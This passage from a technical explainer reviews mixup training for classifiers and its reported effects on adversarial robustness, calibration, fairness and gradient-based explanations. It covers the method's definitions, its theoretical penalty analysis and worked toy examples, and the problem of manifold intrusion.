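# Mixup training: its reported effects on robustness, calibration, fairness and gradient explanations

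## What mixup does, and what the four claims say

Mixup is a method for training classifiers, the models that sort inputs such as photographs into classes such as "cat" and "dog". It trains the model on weighted averages of pairs of inputs, and averages their labels with the same weights. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to address large neural networks' tendency to memorize training data and their sensitivity to tiny, deliberate changes in the input. It takes a few lines of code and adds almost no computation to training.

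Researchers have since credited mixup with four benefits besides higher accuracy. It is supposed to make models more robust to attacks and to changes in the data, bring their stated confidence closer to how often they are right, make them fairer across groups of people, and make their decisions easier to explain through gradients. One view is that these gains all come from the smoother behavior that mixing produces between training examples. Another is that they depend on the data and the training settings, and that some of them come partly from how researchers measure them.

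### From ordinary training to mixup

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each class. In ordinary training every example has a label that puts all its weight on one class: with two classes, [1, 0] for a cat and [0, 1] for a dog. Labels of this kind are called one-hot, or hard. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

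$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. This loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training keeps increasing the model's confidence even after it classifies every training example correctly. The sum also covers only the $n$ training points and doesn't constrain the model between them. A large network can bring the sum close to zero by memorizing those points.

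Mixup changes what goes into the sum. It draws two training examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The model then trains on $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ with the usual loss.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, the first example is a cat and the second is a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the image looks like a double exposure in which the cat dominates. The label becomes 0.7 × [1, 0] + 0.3 × [0, 1] = [0.7, 0.3]. The loss on this blend is smallest, at about 0.61, when the model outputs [0.7, 0.3]. An output of 0.99 for "cat" gives a loss of 1.39 on the blend, compared with 0.01 on the unmixed cat picture. Training on blends therefore penalizes the near-certainty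 that ordinary training encourages on every example.

Mixup aims to produce a model whose output changes linearly between the labels of two examples as the input moves in a straight line from one example to the other. Zhang and colleagues argued that this linear behavior reduces erratic swings in predictions away from the training data. More familiar kinds of data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping a photograph, leave the label unchanged and provide no training signal about the space between classes.

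Two randomly drawn examples may belong to the same class, in which case the image is a blend but the label stays hard. With ten equally common classes, this happens for about one pair in ten. Programs usually mix a batch of examples with a shuffled copy of itself. There is no mixing at test time, so a model that trained mostly on blends has to classify whole images. Descriptions of the method vary slightly. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) pairs each example with a neighbor, whereas the original procedure draws the partner at random from all classes. Zhang and colleagues treated pairing with one of the 200 nearest neighbors as a separate variant.

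Mixup draws the mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The distribution is symmetric around one half, and $\alpha$ sets how evenly mixup typically blends the two examples.

| α | Average share of the larger image | Mixes with at least 90% from one image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 48% |
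| 1 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.60 | under 0.01% |

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each mix becomes one of the two originals, and mixup reduces to ordinary training. At $\alpha = 1$, all mixing weights are equally likely. For very large $\alpha$, every training image is close to a half-and-half blend. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.4 on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller datasets of tiny images. For experiments with deliberately wrong labels, they used values up to 32. Two papers that both report results with mixup may therefore have trained on very different data, with labels of very different softness.

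An experimenter can also use the two halves of mixup separately. Image mixing alone blends the pictures but keeps the hard label of whichever has the larger share, so the 70/30 blend above is labelled simply "cat". Label mixing softens the label. It most resembles label smoothing, an older technique that softens labels without changing the images. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, every cat photograph gets a label of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whereas in mixup the amount depends on the contents of the blend.

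*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the dozens of mixup variants by what they mix and how. Two variants, manifold mixup and CutMix, recur in the evidence. Manifold mixup (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018, *Manifold Mixup*) picks a layer of the network at random and averages the hidden features that the two inputs produce there. When that layer is the input itself, this is plain mixup. CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019, *CutMix*) pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and weights the labels by area. For example, if a cat patch of about 142 by 142 pixels is pasted into a 224 by 224 dog photograph, the result is 60% dog by area, so its label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

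### Robustness

Two different things go by this name. One is resistance to adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs. The attacker usually works with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the model do worse. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the best-known single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

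$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the step does not depend on how strongly the pixel affects the loss.

An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

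$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD often starts from several random points inside the allowed range. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD is much more effective than FGSM at finding adversarial examples. This is because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. If the loss surface curves, a single long step can end at a harmless input even when a damaging one is close by, in a direction that only gradients computed along the way would reveal.

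FGSM therefore underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case, a point that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats. Even the error rate under a strong attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, since a better attack may find more failures. Verma and colleagues explain the distinction using the decision boundary, the surface where the model's predicted class changes. Withstanding a single-step attack is evidence that the boundary has moved away from the data in some directions, but full adversarial robustness requires it to move away in all directions.

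Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and computes gradients from the model itself. In the black-box attacks of the 2017 mixup experiments, the adversarial examples came from a second network, so the results depended partly on how similar the two networks were.

The other kind of robustness involves no attacker, only distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes feature shift, where the inputs look different (photographs of dogs in training, drawings of dogs in use), label shift, where the class frequencies change, and concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes. The usual measure is error on a shifted test set, for example one with added blur or noise. This should be compared with error on the original test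 set, because a model whose error is two points lower on both is more accurate but still loses as much accuracy from the shift as before.

A related task is out-of-distribution detection, in which the model has to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a truck shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, usually by giving them low confidence. Success at this task is weak evidence that the model can recognize a blurred cat, because flagging an input doesn't require classifying it correctly.

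### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. The model is calibrated if this number matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made expected calibration error (ECE) their main measure of the mismatch. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

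$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins. In one bin are 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right. In the other are 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

The model is overconfident at a confidence of 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 predictions were in one bin, average confidence would be 0.78, accuracy would be 0.74, and the ECE would be only 0.04.

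Because confident mistakes do the most harm, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) added a measure in *On Mixup Training* that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each gap by the confidence. Here it gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.054. A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model with 74% accuracy that reports 0.74 for every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot distinguish a safe answer from a doubtful one.

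There is a cheap repair for poor calibration, and any claim for mixup has to reckon with it. Before a network produces probabilities it produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With logits of 2 and 0, the model's confidence is 0.88. It drops to 0.73 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. The method fits $T$ after training by minimizing the cross-entropy loss on held-out data. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. The method is limited because a single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction. In the example with two bins, a temperature above 1 would reduce the overconfidence at 0.9 but worsen the underconfidence at 0.6.

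### Fairness

Fairness claims compare a model's behavior across groups such as men and women, and the answer can depend heavily on the comparison. Two of the common measures apply to a model that outputs a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. Demographic parity requires the predictions to be independent of group membership. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, use a relaxed version that compares average scores. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the averages of $f(x)$ over the people in groups 0 and 1, the gap is

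$$\Delta\mathrm{DP} = |m_0 - m_1|.$$

Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately among people whose true answer is no and people whose true answer is yes, and adds up the two gaps:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EO} = |m_0^{\mathrm{no}} - m_1^{\mathrm{no}}| + |m_0^{\mathrm{yes}} - m_1^{\mathrm{yes}}|$$

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other earn more than the threshold, a perfect predictor has a demographic parity gap of 0.2 and an equalized odds gap of zero. Closing the demographic parity gap would require misclassifying some people.

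Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. It reveals failures that an average can hide. For example, a model that scores 92% on a group making up 95% of the data and 52% on the rest still has an overall accuracy of 90%.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, meaning that its scores match the observed frequencies in each group up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. A model that reports 0.7 for everyone can look perfectly calibrated overall even though the true rate is 0.8 in one half of the population and 0.6 in the other.

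These requirements can be incompatible. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its true rate, so demographic parity fails whenever the true rates differ. A training method can improve one fairness measure and worsen another on the same data, so the claim that mixup makes a model "fairer" is incomplete without a named measure.

### Explanations

An attribution map scores each input feature, usually each pixel for images, by how much it mattered to a prediction. The simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the score for the chosen class changes as each pixel changes. *Expeditious Saliency-guided Mix-up through Random Gradient Thresholding* (2022) credits this kind of map to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014). FGSM uses nearly the same gradient, but of the loss instead of the class score. This overlap is one reason to suspect that robustness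 and explanations might improve together.

Plain gradients tend to look like noise, and four other methods try to do better:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline, often a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each by the change in its pixel. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline.
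- Guided backpropagation alters the computation of the gradient itself. As the signal travels back through the network, the method sets negative values to zero at each rectifier unit. The maps come out crisp, but they are no longer gradients of the model.
- Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works in a late layer of the network. It weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradients and sums them into a coarse heat map laid over the image.

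A map is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and none of these maps is guaranteed to be faithful. If a classifier recognizes cats mainly by the sofas they lie on, a faithful map highlights the sofa, even though a map that traces the cat would look better to a person. One common test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring pixels and compares the fall in the model's output with the fall from deleting random pixels. However, images with deleted pixels look unlike the training data, so part of the fall may come from the strangeness of the image. Measuring the overlap between the map and a box that a person has drawn around the cat tests whether the map agrees with human expectations, rather than whether it is faithful.

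### Where the claims came from

The original paper made only part of the first claim, that mixup increased robustness to adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues reported this after testing with FGSM and a ten-step iterative version of it. They also claimed that mixup helps models learn from data with wrong labels and stabilizes generative adversarial networks. They did not test calibration, performance under distribution shift, fairness or attribution maps, though they measured the size of input gradients at points between training examples.

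The other claims came gradually, and often concerned a variant of mixup. In 2018 Verma and colleagues claimed that manifold mixup improves predictions on images with new deformations. In 2019 Thulasidasan and colleagues took up calibration, which they called a "hitherto untouched aspect of mixup training", and also claimed that mixup reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The same year, Yun and colleagues claimed that CutMix improves robustness to corrupted images. In 2020 Zhang, Deng and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for adversarial robustness in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, relating the mixup loss to the loss under attack.

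Chuang and Mroueh made an early fairness claim in 2021 about a specialized method that uses blends between two groups to penalize unequal treatment. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) later tested plain mixup for multicalibration. The origin of the claim about explanations is less clear. *FMix* (2020) applied Grad-CAM to classifiers trained with mixup, but it did so to study what the networks had learned rather than to show that mixup makes the maps more faithful.

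## The case that one mechanism produces all the benefits

On the single-mechanism view, mixup produces all its reported benefits by encouraging near-linear behavior between training examples. If the output changes gradually everywhere between them, a small deliberate change to an input can't shift the output much. Confidence falls as an input becomes less typical of its class, people who fall between two groups get intermediate scores, and the gradients used for explanations vary little from one input to the next. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) still reflects this view, describing mixup as a structural regularizer (something in training that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) and linking its smoothing to better calibration and robustness.

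The paper that introduced mixup gave the first evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one with mixup and one without, and tested both on blends of random training pairs. They counted a "miss" when the predicted class was neither of the two in the blend. The mixup network had fewer misses and smaller input gradients at these points. They also used smaller gradients to explain its resistance to attacks, arguing that mixup penalizes the gradient of the loss in plausible directions, such as those toward other training points.

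Their other experiments fit the idea that mixup is a general regularizer. Weight decay is a standard regularizer that shrinks a network's weights. Making it five times stronger cut the test error of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 from 5.53% to 5.18%, but raised the error with mixup from 4.24% to 4.68%, as one would expect if mixup already did much of the regularizing. When they replaced half the training labels with random ones, the ordinary network memorized nearly all of them and ended with a test error of 44.6%, compared with 12.7% for mixup with α = 32. Tying each label to its blended image also mattered. Image mixing alone gave an error of 5.17% at best, and label smoothing alone gave 5.02%. Using both without tying the label to the blend gave 4.98%, still well above mixup's 4.24%.

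The measurements between examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the mixup network had trained on blends and the other network had not. They show that training achieved its aim on the lines between examples, but an attacker starts at a real image and can leave those lines in any direction. *Position* (2026) still classes the linearity argument as a heuristic and proposes testing it directly by plotting a network's logits against the mixing weight λ to see whether they follow a straight line. The results would need careful interpretation, because mixup trains the network to produce probabilities, rather than logits, that change linearly with λ. With two classes, a probability of λ corresponds to a logit of log(λ/(1−λ)), which is nearly straight in the middle and very steep at both ends.

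### From blended pairs to three penalties

The mathematical case is stronger, and it comes mainly from the 2020 analysis by Zhang, Deng and colleagues. It is easiest to follow with two classes, labeled 0 and 1. The model computes a score $f(x)$ and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ for class 1. The cross-entropy loss is then

$$\ell(f(x), y) = \log\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big) - y f(x),$$

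also called the logistic loss. The label enters only through the last term, so the loss on a blend $\tilde{x}$ splits exactly into two:

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}) = \lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_j)$$

On average, training on a 70/30 blend of cat and dog with a soft label is therefore the same as showing the model that blend with the hard label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Since the two examples in a pair are interchangeable, one can regroup the whole sum so that every example keeps its own label and moves part of the way toward a random training input $r$:

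$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + a(r - x_i)$$

The fraction $a$ follows a Beta(α, α+1) distribution. Its average is α/(2α+1), which is one third for α = 1 and one seventh for α = 0.2. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) had proved the same equivalence in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*. The name "directional adversarial training" slightly overstates the similarity, because the direction in mixup is random, whereas an adversary would choose the most damaging one.

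So far nothing is approximate. The next step treats $a$ as small and expands the loss around each original example up to terms in $a^2$. Averaging over $a$ and $r$ gives the ordinary loss plus three terms:

$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

Write $\nabla f$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the input, $\bar{x}$ for the mean training input and $S$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how far the data spread in each direction. For the logistic loss, the first term is

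$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(\bar{x} - x_i).$$

This term depends on the slope of the score between each example and the center of the data. For a correctly classified example, it is usually positive when the score becomes less favorable toward the center, and it grows as that change gets steeper. The factor $p_i - y_i$ is the model's remaining error, so examples that the model already fits almost perfectly add almost nothing.

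The second term is

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}\big[S + (x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}\big]\nabla f(x_i).$$

Mixup penalizes the model's squared slope most heavily in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, so the model can remain steep in directions where they hardly differ. The penalty on each example is weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest, at 0.25, for a predicted probability of 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99.

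The third term contains the matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 f$:

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^{\top}\nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\big]$$

This is the curvature term. It favors a score that curves upward near examples of class 1, where the factor $p_i - y_i$ is negative, and downward near examples of class 0, so it does not simply penalize curvature. In networks built from rectifier units (ReLU), which are piecewise linear, the term is zero except where the pieces meet.

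$R_2$ also gives a reason for better accuracy. For linear classifiers of this kind, Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that limiting the covariance-weighted slope also limits the gap between training and test loss. Under their assumptions, the bound on this gap grows with the number of dimensions the data occupy rather than the number of input features. If inputs with 1,000 features all lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, that factor in the bound is about ten times smaller.

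Park, Yun and Chun extended the expansion to every method that mixes two images through a mask. In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022), they showed that mixup penalizes products of gradients equally for all pairs of pixels, whereas CutMix penalizes them more for pixels that are close together. As predicted, CutMix networks trained on small ImageNet pictures had small gradient products at short pixel distances. Park and colleagues also expected CutMix to do better when objects are small and short distances matter, and mixup to do better when objects are large. On 100 ImageNet classes, CutMix was 6.1 points more accurate than mixup with small objects, and mixup was 0.7 points more accurate with large ones. These results support the penalties as a description of real networks, but they also mean that the best kind of smoothing depends on the task.

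### The bound on the adversarial loss

The same expansion works for an attack. If an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most $\eta$ in any direction, the worst-case loss is, to second order,

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(\eta) = \ell + \eta\,|p-y|\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

The slope and the squared slope appear here with the same weights as in $R_1$ and $R_2$. From this resemblance Zhang, Deng and colleagues derived their main theorem:

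$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)\big|$$

The published version replaces $\lVert x_i\rVert$ with a lower limit that holds for all examples. The distance $\eta_i$ has a simple meaning. On average, mixing moves an example a fraction $\mathbb{E}[a]$ of the way to the center of the data, and $\eta_i$ is the part of that move that lies along the gradient. A low mixup loss thus guarantees a low loss under attacks of about that size. The theorem holds under these conditions:

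- There are two classes, and the loss is logistic.
- The model is linear without an intercept, or a ReLU network without bias terms. In both cases $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top}x$, and the score has no curvature at the training points.
- The model classifies every training example correctly. For a misclassified example $R_1$ can turn negative and reward a steeper slope.
- The training inputs have a mean of zero, and none is shorter than a constant times the square root of the number of features.
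- Both sides of the inequality are second-order approximations, not the true losses.
- The attack covers any direction, but its size depends on the angle between gradient and input. Nobody can set it in advance.

The last condition matters most in practice, because the theorem guarantees nothing for an example whose gradient is at right angles to the input. In a small network trained on 100 artificial points with ten features, the smallest cosine between gradient and input rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points had cosines above 0.8. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.061 gives a guaranteed distance of about 2% of the input's length. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limited the claim to small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) extended the theorem, under similar conditions, to mixing in hidden layers with added noise.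 In that paper's tests, however, plain mixup gained little against a seven-step attack.

A bound on the loss is also a weak bound on the number of errors. With two equally common classes and α = 1, the mixup loss can't fall below 0.25, because the soft labels are uncertain. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69. So even if both approximations were exact, the lowest possible mixup loss would still allow the attack to fool up to 36% of the examples.

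### Four points in a plane

A small logistic regression example illustrates the theorem. Two examples of class 1 are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two of class 0 are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The vertical position carries no information about the class, and by symmetry the best linear score is $f(x) = w x_1$. The boundary is the vertical axis, at a distance of 2 from every example, so only the slope $w$ remains to be learned.

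In ordinary training, each increase in the slope $w$ lowers the loss a little, so $w$ keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. With mixup at α = 1, the exact loss is lowest at $w \approx 1.77$, where the model classifies all four points correctly with 97% confidence. The gradient of the score is smaller than in ordinary training, as the view predicts.

The theorem's conditions hold here, and it covers attacks up to a distance of 0.67. At that distance the mixup model has a worst-case loss of about 0.09, and the bound is correct. But an ordinary model stopped at $w = 5$ has a worst-case loss of about 0.001. The theorem bounds the mixup model's loss but doesn't show that ordinary training does worse. Both models also make the same mistakes, because they share a boundary. Attacks shorter than 2 fool neither model, while longer ones can fool both on every point. The mixup model's gentler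 slope lowers only the loss, and only for attacks large enough to cross the boundary, where the model is less confident in its wrong answers. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram et al., 2022) proves more generally that mixup and ordinary training learn the same classifier for a large class of linear models when a straight boundary can separate the classes.

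The example also shows a problem with the expansion. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, the penalties here are $R_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}wq$ and $R_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}w^2q(1-q)$, with no curvature term. As the slope grows, $q$ shrinks much faster than $w^2$ increases, so both penalties approach zero. A model trained on the second-order loss would therefore become ever more confident, just as in ordinary training. The exact mixup loss prevents this because a steep slope raises the loss on blends of opposite classes, but an expansion around the unmixed points with their hard labels loses that effect. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found the approximate loss close to the exact one on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, but a straight boundary can't separate those classes, so logistic regression keeps making errors there and the penalties don't vanish.

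### A second derivation, with soft labels

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020), an independent analysis, always treats the example with the larger share of a blend as the original. Mixup is then exactly equivalent to shrinking every input and label toward its average over the training set, then adding zero-mean random noise to both. With α = 1, the shrinking factor is 0.75, so for two equally common classes a label of 1 becomes 0.875, which is effectively label smoothing. The input noise and label noise are correlated because they come from the same partner example and the same mixing weight.

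Expanding around the shrunken points gives four penalty terms in general and three for cross-entropy. The main one differs from its counterpart in the 2020 robustness paper. It pulls the model's slope toward a target built from the slope of a linear model fitted to the data, and not toward zero. Carratino and colleagues trace this pull to the correlated noise and suggest that it may explain why mixing images and labels independently works less well. On the four points, the two expansions lead to very different models:

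| Loss that training minimizes (α = 1) | Slope $w$ | Confidence on the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| Expansion around the original points | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| Shrunken inputs and labels, no noise | 1.3 | 93% |
| Expansion around the shrunken points | 2.0 | 98% |
| Exact mixup loss | 1.8 | 97% |

Trained networks also behave roughly as this derivation predicts. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss closely matched mixup in loss and accuracy, although Carratino and colleagues had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable. Networks trained with real mixup had smaller penalty values than networks trained without the noise.

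The mechanism has no effect on a linear model trained with squared error. Mixup returns exactly the ordinary least-squares solution, because the model already behaves linearly between examples. With a nonlinear model, mixup can change the solution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with squared error in which ordinary training finds the curve $y = x^2$ and mixup moves the solution away from it.

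This second derivation traces several effects to one procedure and is often read as support for a single mechanism. However, Carratino and colleagues present better calibration, control of the slope, resistance to wrong labels and normalization of the inputs as separate regularizers that reinforce one another. For example, input noise limits the slope through a penalty that fades when the model's predictions become certain, and soft labels keep that penalty active by holding confidence down. This explains well why the benefits might occur together, but it also implies that an experimenter could get some without others by switching off image mixing or label mixing.

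### What the view predicts for each claim

Under the theorem's conditions, mixup training provably gives a low loss under small adversarial attacks. Concluding that fewer attacks will succeed against a deep network with many classes requires further assumptions, most importantly that mixup moves the decision boundary as well as making the slope gentler. The same bound covers accidental changes to an input if they are small enough. It applies only by analogy to blur, new cameras or drawings in place of photographs, because these shifts usually move an image much further than the guaranteed distance.

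The predicted calibration benefit has been only partly derived. Carratino and colleagues proved for linear models that, under a mild condition, softening the labels makes predictions less certain on average. This improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* gives an example where the model is already calibrated. The input is either −1 or 1, and the true probability of a positive label is 1/4 or 3/4, respectively. Ordinary logistic regression reproduces both probabilities exactly. Reducing the slope from that solution lowers the mixup loss, so mixup training gives probabilities closer to one half and makes a perfectly calibrated model underconfident.

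The prediction that mixup produces smoother explanations rests on analogy. A gradient map looks noisy when the gradient changes abruptly from one input to the next, which depends on the model's curvature. The expansion gives little support for the prediction, because its curvature term is zero for ReLU networks away from the joints and can favor curvature in other models. Mixup doesn't guarantee smaller gradients everywhere either. On the four-point problem, the predicted probability changes at a rate of 0.44 at the boundary under mixup, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary model with $w = 5$. At the training points, the rate is higher under mixup, at 0.05 compared with 0.0002, because the ordinary model's output is nearly flat there. The gradient points in the same direction in both models, so a map that shows only the relative importance of the features would be identical.

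The analogy is weakest for fairness. None of the penalty terms refers to groups, and mixup draws its pairs without regard to them. Suppose the average score is 0.3 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The demographic parity gap is 0.2 even if the model's average score rises in a straight line from one group to the other, because the gap depends only on the two endpoints. To shrink the gap, Chuang and Mroueh's Fair Mixup had to add a separate penalty on the change in average score between groups.

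## The case that the effects depend on the data and the training

Mixup assumes that labels change linearly between two examples. A formula, rather than a person, labels each blend, and that label may be wrong. On the conditional view, mixup replaces the problem the user wants to solve with a different one. A good solution to the new problem may also solve the original, depending on where the classes lie relative to one another, how closely the model fits the blends, and what the user measures afterwards.

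People who hold this view can accept the penalties derived from the mixup loss, but they dispute that a smoother model is generally better. If the true class changes abruptly between two examples, a model whose predictions change gradually there is wrong, and fitting the blended examples more closely makes the error worse.

### Manifold intrusion

A blend is most clearly mislabeled when it lands on a real example of another class. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018) introduced the term "manifold intrusion" for this. A class's manifold is the region of input space that its real examples occupy.

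Suppose a model classifies temperature readings, and the training set has one example of each class: "cold" at 0, "mild" at 1 and "hot" at 2. Blending the cold and hot examples equally gives a reading of 1 labeled half cold and half hot. But a reading of 1 is mild, and the blended label gives that class no weight.

With a very large α, every blend is close to half and half. Three of the nine equally likely ordered pairs produce a reading of 1: mild with itself, cold with hot, and hot with cold. Their average label is one third for each class. The best mixup model predicts this average, so it can't classify a mild reading. If cold and hot examples are each twice as common as mild ones, the average label at 1 is only 11% mild, and the model gets every mild reading wrong.

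At α = 1 the cold-hot blends spread over the whole range, and few land near 1. Among all training inputs within 0.1 of the mild example, the average label is 86% mild. A model whose output can change quickly enough around that point will classify the example correctly. The harm in this example depends on α, the class frequencies and how quickly the model's output can change.

Manifold intrusion can occur with only two classes. If an example from one class lies between two examples from the other, blending the outer two can produce a point with the wrong hard label. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) addresses this by mixing only nearby points, and some calibration methods also restrict which pairs are mixed.

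Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, measured how intruding blends affect accuracy on real tabular data. They counted a blend as intruding if its nearest training example belonged to neither of the two mixed classes, and trained with and without such blends on 38 datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features. Removing the intruding blends raised accuracy by more than 1% on 24 datasets and changed it by at most 1% on the other 14. They also listed five real datasets on which mixup was 7.6 to 12.4 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. These were examples of failure, so they don't indicate how common such losses are.

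Even without intrusion, mixup's straight-line labels can be wrong. When two classes form tight, well-separated clusters, the true probability between them follows a steep S-shaped curve. In one of Sohn and colleagues' examples, an S-shaped label gives a 70/30 blend more than 99.9% for the first class, where mixup gives it 70%. Fitting the straight-line labels moved the decision boundary closer to one of the classes than ordinary training did. On 160 real datasets, with intruding blends removed, S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy than mixup's on 87, equal on 23 and lower on 50. Straight-line labels are therefore often a poor choice for small tabular datasets, but S-shaped labels aren't reliably better.

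### Reading the blends of sentences

A person can look at a blended image, but text models usually mix embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside the model, which people can't read. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns these embeddings back into text. The researchers trained a small adaptor to translate sentence embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, into the input space of Llama 3, a 2024 model that can generate text. Llama learned to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding. The researchers then mixed two embeddings, had Llama generate a sentence from the result, and checked by hand whether the sentence fitted the mixed label.

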